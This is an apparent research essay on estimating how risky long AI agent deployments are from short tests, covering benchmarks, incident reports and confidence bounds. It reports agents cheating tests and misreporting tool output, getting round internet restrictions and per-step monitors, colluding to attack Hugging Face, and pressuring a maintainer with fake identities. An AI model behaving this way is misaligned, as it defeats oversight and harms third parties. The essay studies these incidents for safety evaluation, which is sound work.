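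Each of these jobs is easy, so separate short tests of ordering, pricing and stocking would suggest that the business will do well. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and measured its net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock. The days in the table are averages.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day context filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
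| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

A person who ran the business once, for five hours, finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on average, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in the worst one. o3-mini earned much less than Sonnet on average but made a profit in four of its five runs. Five runs are too few to show which model is more reliable, since the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's chance of making a profit is 15% to 95%.

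### How the runs derailed

Most failures began when the agent told its assistant to stock the machine on the morning of a delivery. The supplier's email had given the delivery date, but the goods could arrive later that day. The agent got an error because the goods weren't there yet, and it treated a delay of a few hours as a disaster. Checking the inventory again later would have solved the problem.

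In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini started describing its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily demands for a refund on goods that had arrived, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

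Agents rarely recovered after derailing. Gemini 2.0 Flash had announced by message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. A Markov model that treated "derailed" as an end state would be slightly wrong for these agents, but much more accurate than a model without that state.

The risk was concentrated on delivery mornings, so a constant daily hazard rate would describe it poorly. A test of the first few days might end before any delivery was due, but a trial started from a checkpoint on a delivery morning, before the goods arrived, would measure the main risk in a few steps. Short tests could therefore have predicted many of these failures, but evaluators needed long runs to learn where to start them.

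### Whether a full context caused the failures

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed because their contexts had filled up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, so they concluded that growing input can't fully explain the failures.

The correlation is weak evidence, because excluding one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it from 0.17 to 0.81. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence that one event causes the other, since an agent that uses few messages per simulated day will reach both on a later day regardless.

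Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its context filled, and Sonnet stopped 51 days after. If a lengthening context were the cause, performance should have dropped while the context was still growing. Later failures could instead come from lost information, because the oldest messages start to drop out once the context is full. A separate experiment provides evidence against that explanation, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context than with a smaller one. However, that experiment had only five runs per setting and used a fairly weak model.

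Later versions of the test are longer and include other agents. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark, reports that Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and has an Arena in which several agents compete, each with one machine. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to agents sold in late 2026.

### Software jobs that take people weeks

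Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *SWE-Marathon*. They gave agents 20 software jobs, such as building a working copy of the chat program Slack, and estimated that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The agents had between two and ten hours and weren't told the limit. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted every job five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

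METR's curve gives success rates in the same general range. Assuming the average slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, would complete about 26% of 40-hour tasks and 5% of 400-hour tasks. This agreement only loosely supports the curve, because SWE-Marathon used different models, imposed time limits, and estimated the human times instead of measuring them.

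Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed runs and found that in 141 of them the software had crashed before the agent did anything. An evaluator who counted those crashes against the agent would greatly overestimate its hazard rate at the first step.

### Why compaction went with failure

All 71 SWE-Marathon runs that used compaction failed, perhaps because stuck agents fill their contexts sooner. The comparison with runs that didn't use compaction also mixes different models. All these runs used the Terminus 2 harness, which ran seven models, three with contexts of roughly 200,000 to 260,000 tokens and four with about a million. The three with smaller contexts have to compact much earlier, and if they are also the weaker models, compaction would correlate with failure even if every summary were perfect.

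Switching compaction on and off in the same model is a better test. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports such comparisons for models with short contexts. In one model trained without compaction, switching it on lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.5% to 48.2%. In another, it raised the score from 58.3% to 62.5%. Compaction generally helped models that had not been trained with it, because it let them continue past their context limit. Its effect thus depends partly on the alternative, since a poor summary may be worse than a complete history but better than having to stop.

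Summaries probably still lose things that agents need. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 tasks that had been solved in all three screening runs before compaction. After compaction, models solved 56.7% of them on average, and the best model solved 68.5%. Some of that drop comes from how the tasks were chosen, since an agent that succeeds three times in a row may still fail on later runs. If success rates on the candidate tasks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the tasks that passed screening would have an average rate of 80%, and compaction would account for the fall from 80% to 56.7%.

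### Warning signs before failure

A single pass or fail result is less informative as runs get longer, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues, so researchers increasingly look for signs of trouble within the run. One such sign in SWE-Marathon was an agent repeating the same tool call, in one case 877 times in a row. With Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition to 3.2% in those with the most. Of the other four main harnesses, two showed a similar decline, from about 10% to zero, and two showed no steady decline.

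It isn't clear how much warning repetition gives of failure. Desai and colleagues measured repetition over whole runs, and a run that has already gone wrong and keeps going has more time to produce a long series of identical calls. Hard jobs may also cause both repetition and failure. To forecast failure from repetition, an evaluator would have to measure repetition at a fixed point, say after an hour, and check whether it predicts which runs of the same job fail later.

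Desai and colleagues also sorted 526 failures by cause. The agent submitted code that didn't work in 42% of them and ran out of time in 31%. In 524 of the 526, there was some weakness in how the agent checked its work. The same count for successful runs would make this figure much more informative. It suggests that runs go wrong at the checking stage, but poor checking wouldn't help predict failure if it were just as common in runs that succeed.

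### Cheating in a known number of runs

SWE-Marathon has an advantage for the harm question because the number of runs is known. Desai and colleagues used a language model to help search all 1,300 runs for attempts to cheat the tests. They found at least one suspicious action in 13.8% of runs. In 10.2% of runs, the agent handed in work designed to get round the tests, but none of that work passed.

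The rates differ widely between models. GPT-5.5 handed in such work in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The harness may also matter, since cheating accounted for 57% of the GPT-5.5 failures examined on Terminus 2 and 24% of those examined on OpenAI's own harness. An average for long programming runs would therefore be wrong for almost any particular agent. The true rates may be higher, because the search could only find cheating that left traces.

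### What OpenAI's earlier evaluations missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. It often kept trying when a technical restriction blocked it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

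In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal chat system. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. A test with a 30-minute limit would have recorded no breach, however many times an evaluator repeated it. Earlier models gave up on publishing, so evaluators would not have seen the risk in those models' records either.

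Other problems appeared only when someone looked at several steps together. The model divided up something an automated check would have blocked, so that each step looked acceptable and passed. A monitor that judges one action at a time uses too coarse a state to detect this. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember made them follow their instructions for longer.

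OpenAI paused the model, built new evaluations from the incidents, added a monitor that reads the whole run, and restored limited access. It reports that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use, but gives no figures. If so, short tests can help predict behaviour in long runs when they start from situations the agent actually got into, as the bounds from imitation learning suggested. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying incidents of this kind.

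### 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

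If the 19 actions had been independent and equally likely to occur in any run, they would have affected about

122 × (1 − (121/122)¹⁹) = 17.7 runs

Only 10 were affected, so the actions were clustered. This is partly because the models differed. The table gives the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs affected | Runs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14.2 |
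| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 19 | 10 | 16.2 |

Allowing for differences between models lowers the expected number only from 17.7 to 16.2, so most of the clustering happened among runs of the same model. This clustering is very unlikely to be chance, because 17 independent actions spread at random over 43 runs would affect nine or fewer runs only about once in 3,000 times.

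AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly. The runs also weren't fully separate, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Mythos 5 took an average of 0.4 actions per run. If the actions were independent, about 33% of runs would contain at least one, but the observed share was 21% because the actions were clustered. Treating them as independent therefore overstates how many runs go wrong and understates how many actions occur in those that do. The next section gives formulas for correlated risks of this kind.

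The 95% interval for the 21% figure would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They weren't, so the interval is wider. The 44 runs without an incident also don't prove that the other five models are safe. If each run had a 6.6% chance of an incident, 44 independent runs would all be free of incidents about one time in 20. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, or to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional test.

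### How agents drew one another into an attack

In the same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system. About 700 of those joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 records of runs. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

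The trouble began because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the method the instructions required. Agents assigned these programs looked for ways to cheat, and they could use the message board to pool what they found. One agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the newcomer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

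Once one agent had confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. It's unclear how much of the rise was due to persuasion, because the messages that might have persuaded agents also gave them a method that worked. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but cited helping their "peers" as a reason for joining.

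The agents had found a way to calculate the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They carried out the attack mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Because the agents shared a board, the error affected hundreds of runs instead of just one.

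A test of one agent working alone would miss all of this, because an agent's next step depended on what others had posted. If interacting agents count as a single system, as in the theory section, the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700. The apparent rate of attack also depends on which agents are counted. The attackers were about 58% of the agents on the board, but at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI had started, if it had started at least 20,000.

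The records have faults that matter for any model fitted to them. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the records they examined, agents had falsified the output of some of their own tool calls, apparently as small tests of the technique. A Markov chain fitted to such records would include steps that never happened. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do much of the reading of the records, and they caught it making errors.

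### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Companies describe the runs that go wrong but seldom say how many went well. OpenAI describes two serious incidents but doesn't say how many runs its staff had started. The rate would be 1% if they had started 200 runs and 0.01% if they had started 20,000. OpenAI also reports no serious evasion of its safeguards in the weeks after it restored access to the model, which is reassuring only if staff used the model a lot during those weeks.

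AISI's figures are more useful because its staff reviewed all 122 runs, including the uneventful ones, but they are still hard to convert into a rate per hour or per step. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so some of the uneventful runs may have ended before anything could go wrong. The conditions were also far from ordinary use: filters were off, and some agents had reason to think their challenges were impossible.

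A model's record of safe long runs is weak evidence about its successor. OpenAI retrained its model after the incidents, so the old version's incident rate no longer applies. Newer models may have stopped misreading delivery emails, but they also persist longer, which has led to failures that earlier models gave up too soon to produce. The situations in which older agents went wrong are easier to reuse than their failure rates. An evaluator can start a new model on the morning of a delivery, or with a blocked upload or an impossible task, and measure how often it goes wrong.

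## Estimating the risk of a long deployment from short evaluations

A company that wants to let a new agent work for weeks seldom has a failure rate from earlier deployments, so it must estimate the risk from tests. Those tests often produce no failures. This result puts an upper limit on the risk at each step, but rarely one low enough to rule out harm over a long deployment. The chance of harm also depends on whether failures occur independently or share a cause, and tests without failures can't show which.

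### What a clean test allows

Suppose an agent takes 3,000 steps in a test without an unsafe action, and the steps are independent and equally risky. If the risk per step is p, the probability of no unsafe actions in the test is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.0998%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 0.1%.

At that limit, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. After n clean steps, the limit for a run of L steps is

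1 − 0.05^(L/n)

For a run as long as the test, the limit is 95%. Lowering the limit for a 1,000-step run to 1% would take about 298,000 test steps without a failure.

The 63% is the highest plausible risk given the test result, not a best estimate. An evaluator who considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely before the test would estimate a 25% chance (1,000/4,001) of an unsafe action in the next 1,000 steps. Someone with good reasons to expect a safe agent would give a lower figure, but that figure would depend more on those reasons than on the test.

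### Assumptions behind the limit

The calculation assumes that:

- each step has the same risk, early or late, in the test or in deployment;
- the steps are independent;
- the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks in deployment;
- reviewers notice every unsafe action;
- the agent acts in a test as it would in real use;
- the model, the harness and the instructions stay the same.

If reviewers notice only half of the unsafe actions, the upper limit on the risk of an unsafe action rises from 0.1% to 0.2% a step, and from 63% to 86% over 1,000 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the verdicts when a model does the reviewing.

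It also recommends treating tasks as clusters, because steps within a task are correlated. Suppose the 3,000 steps come from only ten tasks, and the agent misbehaves regularly on some kinds of task and never on others. If all ten tasks are clean, they count as only ten observations, and the agent could still plausibly misbehave on 26% of tasks. More steps on the same ten tasks would not lower that figure.

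Treating finished runs as if the agent had kept working unobserved can overestimate risk. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action and a 1% chance of finishing at each step. This method gives an estimated risk of 63% over 1,000 steps. But an agent that has finished can't cause harm later, so the true risk is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore counts completion as a competing way for a run to end. The 63% estimate is right only for an agent that keeps working for all 1,000 steps.

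### The expected number of unsafe actions

One calculation needs no assumption about dependence. Let N be the number of unsafe actions in a run of L steps. Its average is the sum of the rates at each step:

E[N] = P(unsafe at step 1) + P(unsafe at step 2) + … + P(unsafe at step L)

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unsafe action at each of 1,000 steps, it will take an average of one unsafe action per run, whether those actions are spread evenly across runs or concentrated in a few.

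History still matters, because the rates must be measured in the states that long runs reach. The made-up agent from earlier has a 0.1% chance per step of breaking an instruction when the instruction is in its context, and a 2% chance when it isn't. Suppose the agent compacts its context every 100 steps, with a 10% chance of losing the instruction each time. Tests with the instruction in place would predict one breach in 1,000 steps, but the agent would average 7.6 breaches.

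The average rates alone are not enough to estimate the chance of at least one breach. Combining them as if the steps were independent gives 99.95%. The true figure is 85%, because breaches are concentrated in the runs that lose the instruction. The other 39% of runs never lose it, and more than a third of those finish without a breach. An evaluator with only the clean-start rate would have underestimated the risk, predicting 63%.

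Measurements show an error in the same direction. In game-playing runs, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that multiplying the average error-free rates of the steps understated how often whole runs stayed free of errors. This held for both models tested, at every length beyond a few steps. The paper also derives an upper limit on this error from the correlation between steps, but in a typical case with 20 steps the limit exceeds 1 once the correlation reaches about 0.13, so it gives no information about long runs.

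For a deployment of any length, the chance of at least one unsafe action is at most the expected number of unsafe actions. If the true probabilities of an unsafe action at each step add up to 0.01 over the whole deployment, the chance of at least one is at most 1%, however the steps depend on one another. This bound is useful only when the total is well below one.

### Runs that share a cause

The same distinction applies when a company runs many agents. If it starts 1,000 independent runs, each with a 0.1% risk of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 63%.

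Now let all the risk come from a condition that the runs share, such as a faulty update to the harness or a malicious instruction on a web page that every agent reads. The condition has a 1% chance of occurring, and each run then fails with a 10% chance. The risk of any single run is still 0.1%, but the incidents arrive together:

| | Independent runs | Shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of incidents | 1 | 1 |
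| Chance of at least one incident | 63% | 1% |
| Average number when there is at least one | 1.6 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of the number | 1 | 10 |

Whether the shared condition or independent runs are worse depends on the harm. If staff can repair one incident easily but not 100 at once, the shared condition may be worse, even though an incident is much less likely. If a single incident is a catastrophe, independent runs are far more dangerous.

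*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the general inequality. Let ξ be the shared condition, p(ξ) the chance of an event in each run under that condition, and R the average of p(ξ). If the runs are independent once ξ is fixed, then for k runs

P(event in all k runs) = E[p(ξ)ᵏ] ≥ Rᵏ

P(event in at least one run) = 1 − E[(1 − p(ξ))ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ

For k ≥ 2, the two sides are equal only if p(ξ) is constant. The paper's result is for successes, but it also holds for incidents. A shared condition makes it more likely that every run has an incident and less likely that at least one does.

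The inequality can fail when runs affect one another or when a fixed set of hazards is divided among them, and assuming independence can then underestimate the risk. Suppose exactly one task in a batch of 1,000 contains a trap that always causes an incident, and the company assigns the tasks at random, one to each run. Each run has a 0.1% risk, but the chance of at least one incident is 100%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests looking for shared conditions by comparing how often all k trials have the event with Rᵏ, the rate expected if the trials were independent. In the example, two runs on the same occasion both fail one time in 10,000, whereas independent runs would both fail one time in a million. The comparison is uninformative if no failures are observed, because both figures are then zero.

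A large test can also miss a shared condition. If the company does 3,000 test runs on one occasion, there is a 99% chance that the condition is absent and every run is clean. It would take about 300 separate occasions to have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once. An evaluator who suspects the cause can create it and needs far fewer runs. With the malicious web page in place, 29 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

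### Clean checkpoint trials and repeated attempts

Some harms require an agent to reach several milestones in a row. To set up a copy of itself on another computer, for example, an agent might have to get money, rent a server, install software and start the copy. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails every checkpoint trial at every milestone, a record they call a clean sheet. They ask what an evaluator can conclude from this record about how likely the agent is to complete the task in deployment if it can make B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone.

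Let the task have k milestones, and let pᵢ be the agent's chance of passing milestone i in a checkpoint trial. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, then

P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The agent needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can end at any attempt from k to B, so there are B − k + 1 possible streaks, each with a probability of at most the product.

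If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, the successes needn't be consecutive. The number of streaks gives way to the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B:

P(completion within B attempts) ≤ C(B, k) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

With four milestones and 100 attempts, the multiplier is 97 in the first formula and about 3.9 million in the second. The general theorem also covers tasks where the agent saves progress only at certain checkpoints.

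The theorem assumes, as described earlier, that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that nothing in its history raises its chance at a milestone above the rate in the checkpoint trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the second assumption the transport assumption. It must hold after every possible history, including anything in the agent's memory. The agent may still adapt, remember and receive help, as long as this doesn't raise its chance above that rate. Every attempt must also count towards B, and a failure must erase all the progress it is supposed to erase.

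### How much evidence a certificate needs

For a small risk limit ε and an allowed error rate α, they also calculate the smallest clean sheet that can establish the limit. When the agent loses all progress after a failure, the total number of failed trials needed is approximately

ln(1/α) × (B/ε)^(1/k)

When it keeps all its progress, the number is approximately

ln(1/α) × B / (k! × ε)^(1/k)

With four milestones, a million attempts in deployment, a risk limit of one in 10,000 and 97.5% confidence, the evaluation needs about 1,200 failed trials in all if the agent always returns to the start. It needs about 16 million if the agent keeps all its progress. If the agent saves its progress only after the second milestone, the general formula gives about 31,000. Doubling the number of deployment attempts raises these requirements by 19%, 100% and 41%, respectively.

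No method that guarantees the same error rate can do much better when the agent truly has no chance at any milestone. To reach this minimum, an evaluator must divide the trials almost equally among the milestones that remain a real obstacle. A milestone that stands alone between two checkpoints may no longer be an obstacle, because an agent with a million attempts will probably pass it eventually, and in that case trials on it add almost nothing.

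Steps that always succeed can reduce the number of failed trials needed. In a six-step example with 100 attempts and a 1% limit, the first step and the last two always succeed, so the evaluator tests only the middle three. Each failure uses up an attempt on repeating the first step, and accounting for this lowers the number from 78 to 63.

If a single unsafe action is enough to cause the harm, k is 1 and there is no gain from multiplying several small probabilities. By the exact calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the total risk over 1,000 attempts is at most 1% again requires about 298,000 clean trials.

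A certificate of this kind also requires the agent to fail every trial. A single success leaves the question unresolved under the rule, so the rule suits agents that can't yet do any part of the task. A capable agent will probably pass at least one milestone, and the evaluator then needs a different calculation.

### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to results from Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluation of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on tasks related to self-proliferation. In the task "Implement paper", both models failed all ten unguided trials at each of the four milestones. Google DeepMind reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds. The bound assumes uniform priors and gives no guarantee about a campaign of many attempts.

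The reanalysis asks which success rates would produce 40 failures in 40 trials at least one time in 40. If all four milestones have the same rate, that rate can be as high as 8.8%. The product of four such rates is about one in 16,600. The question is then how many attempts the agent can make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%:

| What a failure erases | Largest deployment with a risk of at most 1% |
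|---|---|
| All progress | 169 attempts by the formula, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| Nothing but the attempt | 10 attempts |
| All progress, counting complete trials | 166 trials |

A trial here means one pass from the start until the first failure or completion, so it can contain several attempts.

From the same 40 failures, we can thus certify 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. By 100 attempts, an agent that loses all its progress has at most a 0.6% chance of completing the task, while one that keeps its progress has a 98% chance at a rate of 8.8% per milestone.

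For long runs, it is often more realistic to assume that the agent keeps its progress after a failure. An agent that has rented a server still has it after failing to install the software, and its files and notes persist across attempts. More trials help much less when progress is kept. With 20 failures per milestone instead of 10, the certified number of attempts rises from 169 to 2,427 if failures erase all progress, but only from 10 to 19 if they erase none.

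### When a shared cause raises the risk

A shared condition lowered the chance of any incident in the fleet of 1,000 runs, but it raises the chance of a harm that needs every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor decides whether all the attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. The factor might be whether the agent has found an administrator's password.

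Suppose the factor is favourable in 8.8% of campaigns. Each checkpoint trial starts afresh, so it succeeds 8.8% of the time at every milestone, a rate that the 40 failures don't rule out. Multiplying the rates for the four milestones gives a one in 16,600 chance of passing them all. The true chance is 8.8%, nearly 1,500 times as high, because an agent that has passed the first milestone must have the password and will pass the others too. This breaks the transport assumption.

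The checkpoint trials must give an upper bound on the success rate at each milestone for an agent that has just passed the earlier ones. A correct average at each milestone isn't enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite software reliability research which found that testing components separately has no advantage over testing the whole system if failures can depend on one another in any way.

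Evaluators can test for some violations by starting trials from saved runs in which the agent passed the earlier milestones itself, because the agent's context or files would then include the password. But no such runs exist for an agent that fails every trial at the first milestone, so the assumption is hardest to check for the agents that the certificate is meant for.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

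A test that produces no harmful responses doesn't show how close the model came to giving one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this by estimating each test query's probability of producing a harmful response, even if the model's actual response is harmless. The highest of these probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so the paper extrapolates them to a larger deployment.

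The method converts each query's probability p of producing the behaviour to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extending the line forecasts the highest score in a deployment.

As an invented example, suppose queries are ranked by their probability p of causing harm, and p is 0.0006% for the query at the top 1% and 0.25% for the query at the top 0.1%. This tenfold increase in rarity halves −ln p from 12 to 6. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, −ln p will be 3 at one query in 10,000 and 1.5 at one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 5% and 22%. The worst query in a test of 1,000 would then almost always be harmless, but the predicted probability of harm from the worst of 100,000 would be 22%.

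The researchers tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast deployments of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They also forecast the chance that at least one response in a deployment contains a specific harmful text. These forecasts, when based on 1,000 queries, were typically off by a factor of about 20. If the true risk were 1%, such an error would put the forecast at 0.05% or 20%.

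In a test closer to agent behaviour, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how often prompts would make the model choose the harmful option were typically off by a factor of about 11. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not match behaviour on open-ended prompts.

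Forecasting risk from the highest test scores assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and a long run violates this when it reaches states that short tests don't include. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how forecasts end up too low when tests miss rare cases. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The highest test scores then come only from ordinary prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, even though the test and deployment prompts were random samples of the same set.

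Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model to make its worst scores easier to forecast. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. For an agent trained to move through a grid with rare traps, the forecast error fell by a factor of 14. Each grid layout counts as one input and its score covers a complete run, so the forecast doesn't need to combine steps. But for an agent that works for days, even a few hundred complete runs may be impractical.

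### Making rare failures easier to measure

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text, because sampling enough responses to measure harm in general takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this with importance sampling. The evaluator steers the model so that it fails more often, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the steering. If a particular harmful response is 1,000 times as likely after steering, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

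The method works badly if the steered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose an agent leaks data equally often by email and through a public log, but steering mostly increases leaks by email. Most samples will contain no leak through the log, so the estimate will usually be about half the true value. Occasionally a leak through the log will appear, and its enormous weight will push the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

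Another approach splits a rare event into less rare stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses it for specific outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For an agent, 10% of runs might open a confidential file, 5% of the runs restarted from those states might draft a message to an outsider, and 2% of the runs restarted from the drafts might send it. Multiplying these rates gives an overall probability of 0.01%. A few hundred runs at each stage would give a rough estimate, while 10,000 ordinary runs would produce only one such event on average.

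Each stage starts from states that the agent reached itself, as in Højmark and colleagues' test of the milestone method. The evaluator needs a representative sample of those states, because an estimate based on one saved draft would apply only to runs that reach that draft. Leaks that skip the draft need a separate estimate.

### How OpenAI forecasts behaviour before release

Developers use safety evaluations to support decisions about release. They may do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to connect the system's behaviour in tests to its future behaviour in use, and OpenAI has described one way to do this.

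OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for supplementing targeted evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off at some point. The new model writes the next response, and an audit of these responses gives a forecast rate for each kind of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared forecasts for GPT-5.4 with rates after release. For categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from difficult prompts.

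The method is useful for estimating expected counts because its starting states come from real use, including long conversations, and because the model is no more likely to think it is being tested than it is in ordinary use. These advantages support two of the assumptions behind the limit from a clean test.

In the tenth turn of a simulated conversation, the new model responds to nine turns of the earlier model's work, so the forecast leaves out the effect of the new model's own earlier mistakes. A new model that makes worse early guesses, or persists longer when blocked, will reach states that the old conversations don't contain. The rates are correct for the new model's first response after it takes over, but adding them up over a long run assumes that both models reach similar states.

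Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step may depend on files, accounts and network services that have changed since the original conversation and that the evaluator has to reconstruct. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) calls tool use the hardest case, although its results suggest that simulation can help there too.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation also cannot reliably detect very rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million responses would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service that produces a billion responses daily. The simulation can therefore support claims about fairly common misbehaviour, but claims about catastrophic behaviour need other evidence.

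### Objections and replies

Upper limits make almost every agent look dangerous. A perfectly safe agent that passes a 3,000-step test gets the same 63% limit as one that passes but will soon fail, and a company that required a 1% limit for every long run would approve very few. The limit is still informative because it shows that the test isn't enough evidence that the agent is safe for 1,000 steps. A lower estimate must rely on other evidence, such as software that makes the harmful action impossible or long experience with a similar agent, which the company can then examine directly.

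Staff may intervene long before an agent has taken 1,000 unsafe steps, and monitoring can considerably reduce the expected number of incidents. If a monitor stops 95% of unsafe actions before they do harm, a risk of 0.1% a step becomes 0.005%, and the chance of harm in 1,000 steps falls from 63% to about 5%. But the 95% is an estimate from a limited test. SafetyDrift's monitor, for example, caught 36 of 38 violations, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18%. At that rate, the chance of harm would be about 16%. The monitor's misses may also share a cause, in which case a method that gets past it once will do so repeatedly. Stopping the deployment after the first incident limits further harm only if the incidents don't happen at the same time.

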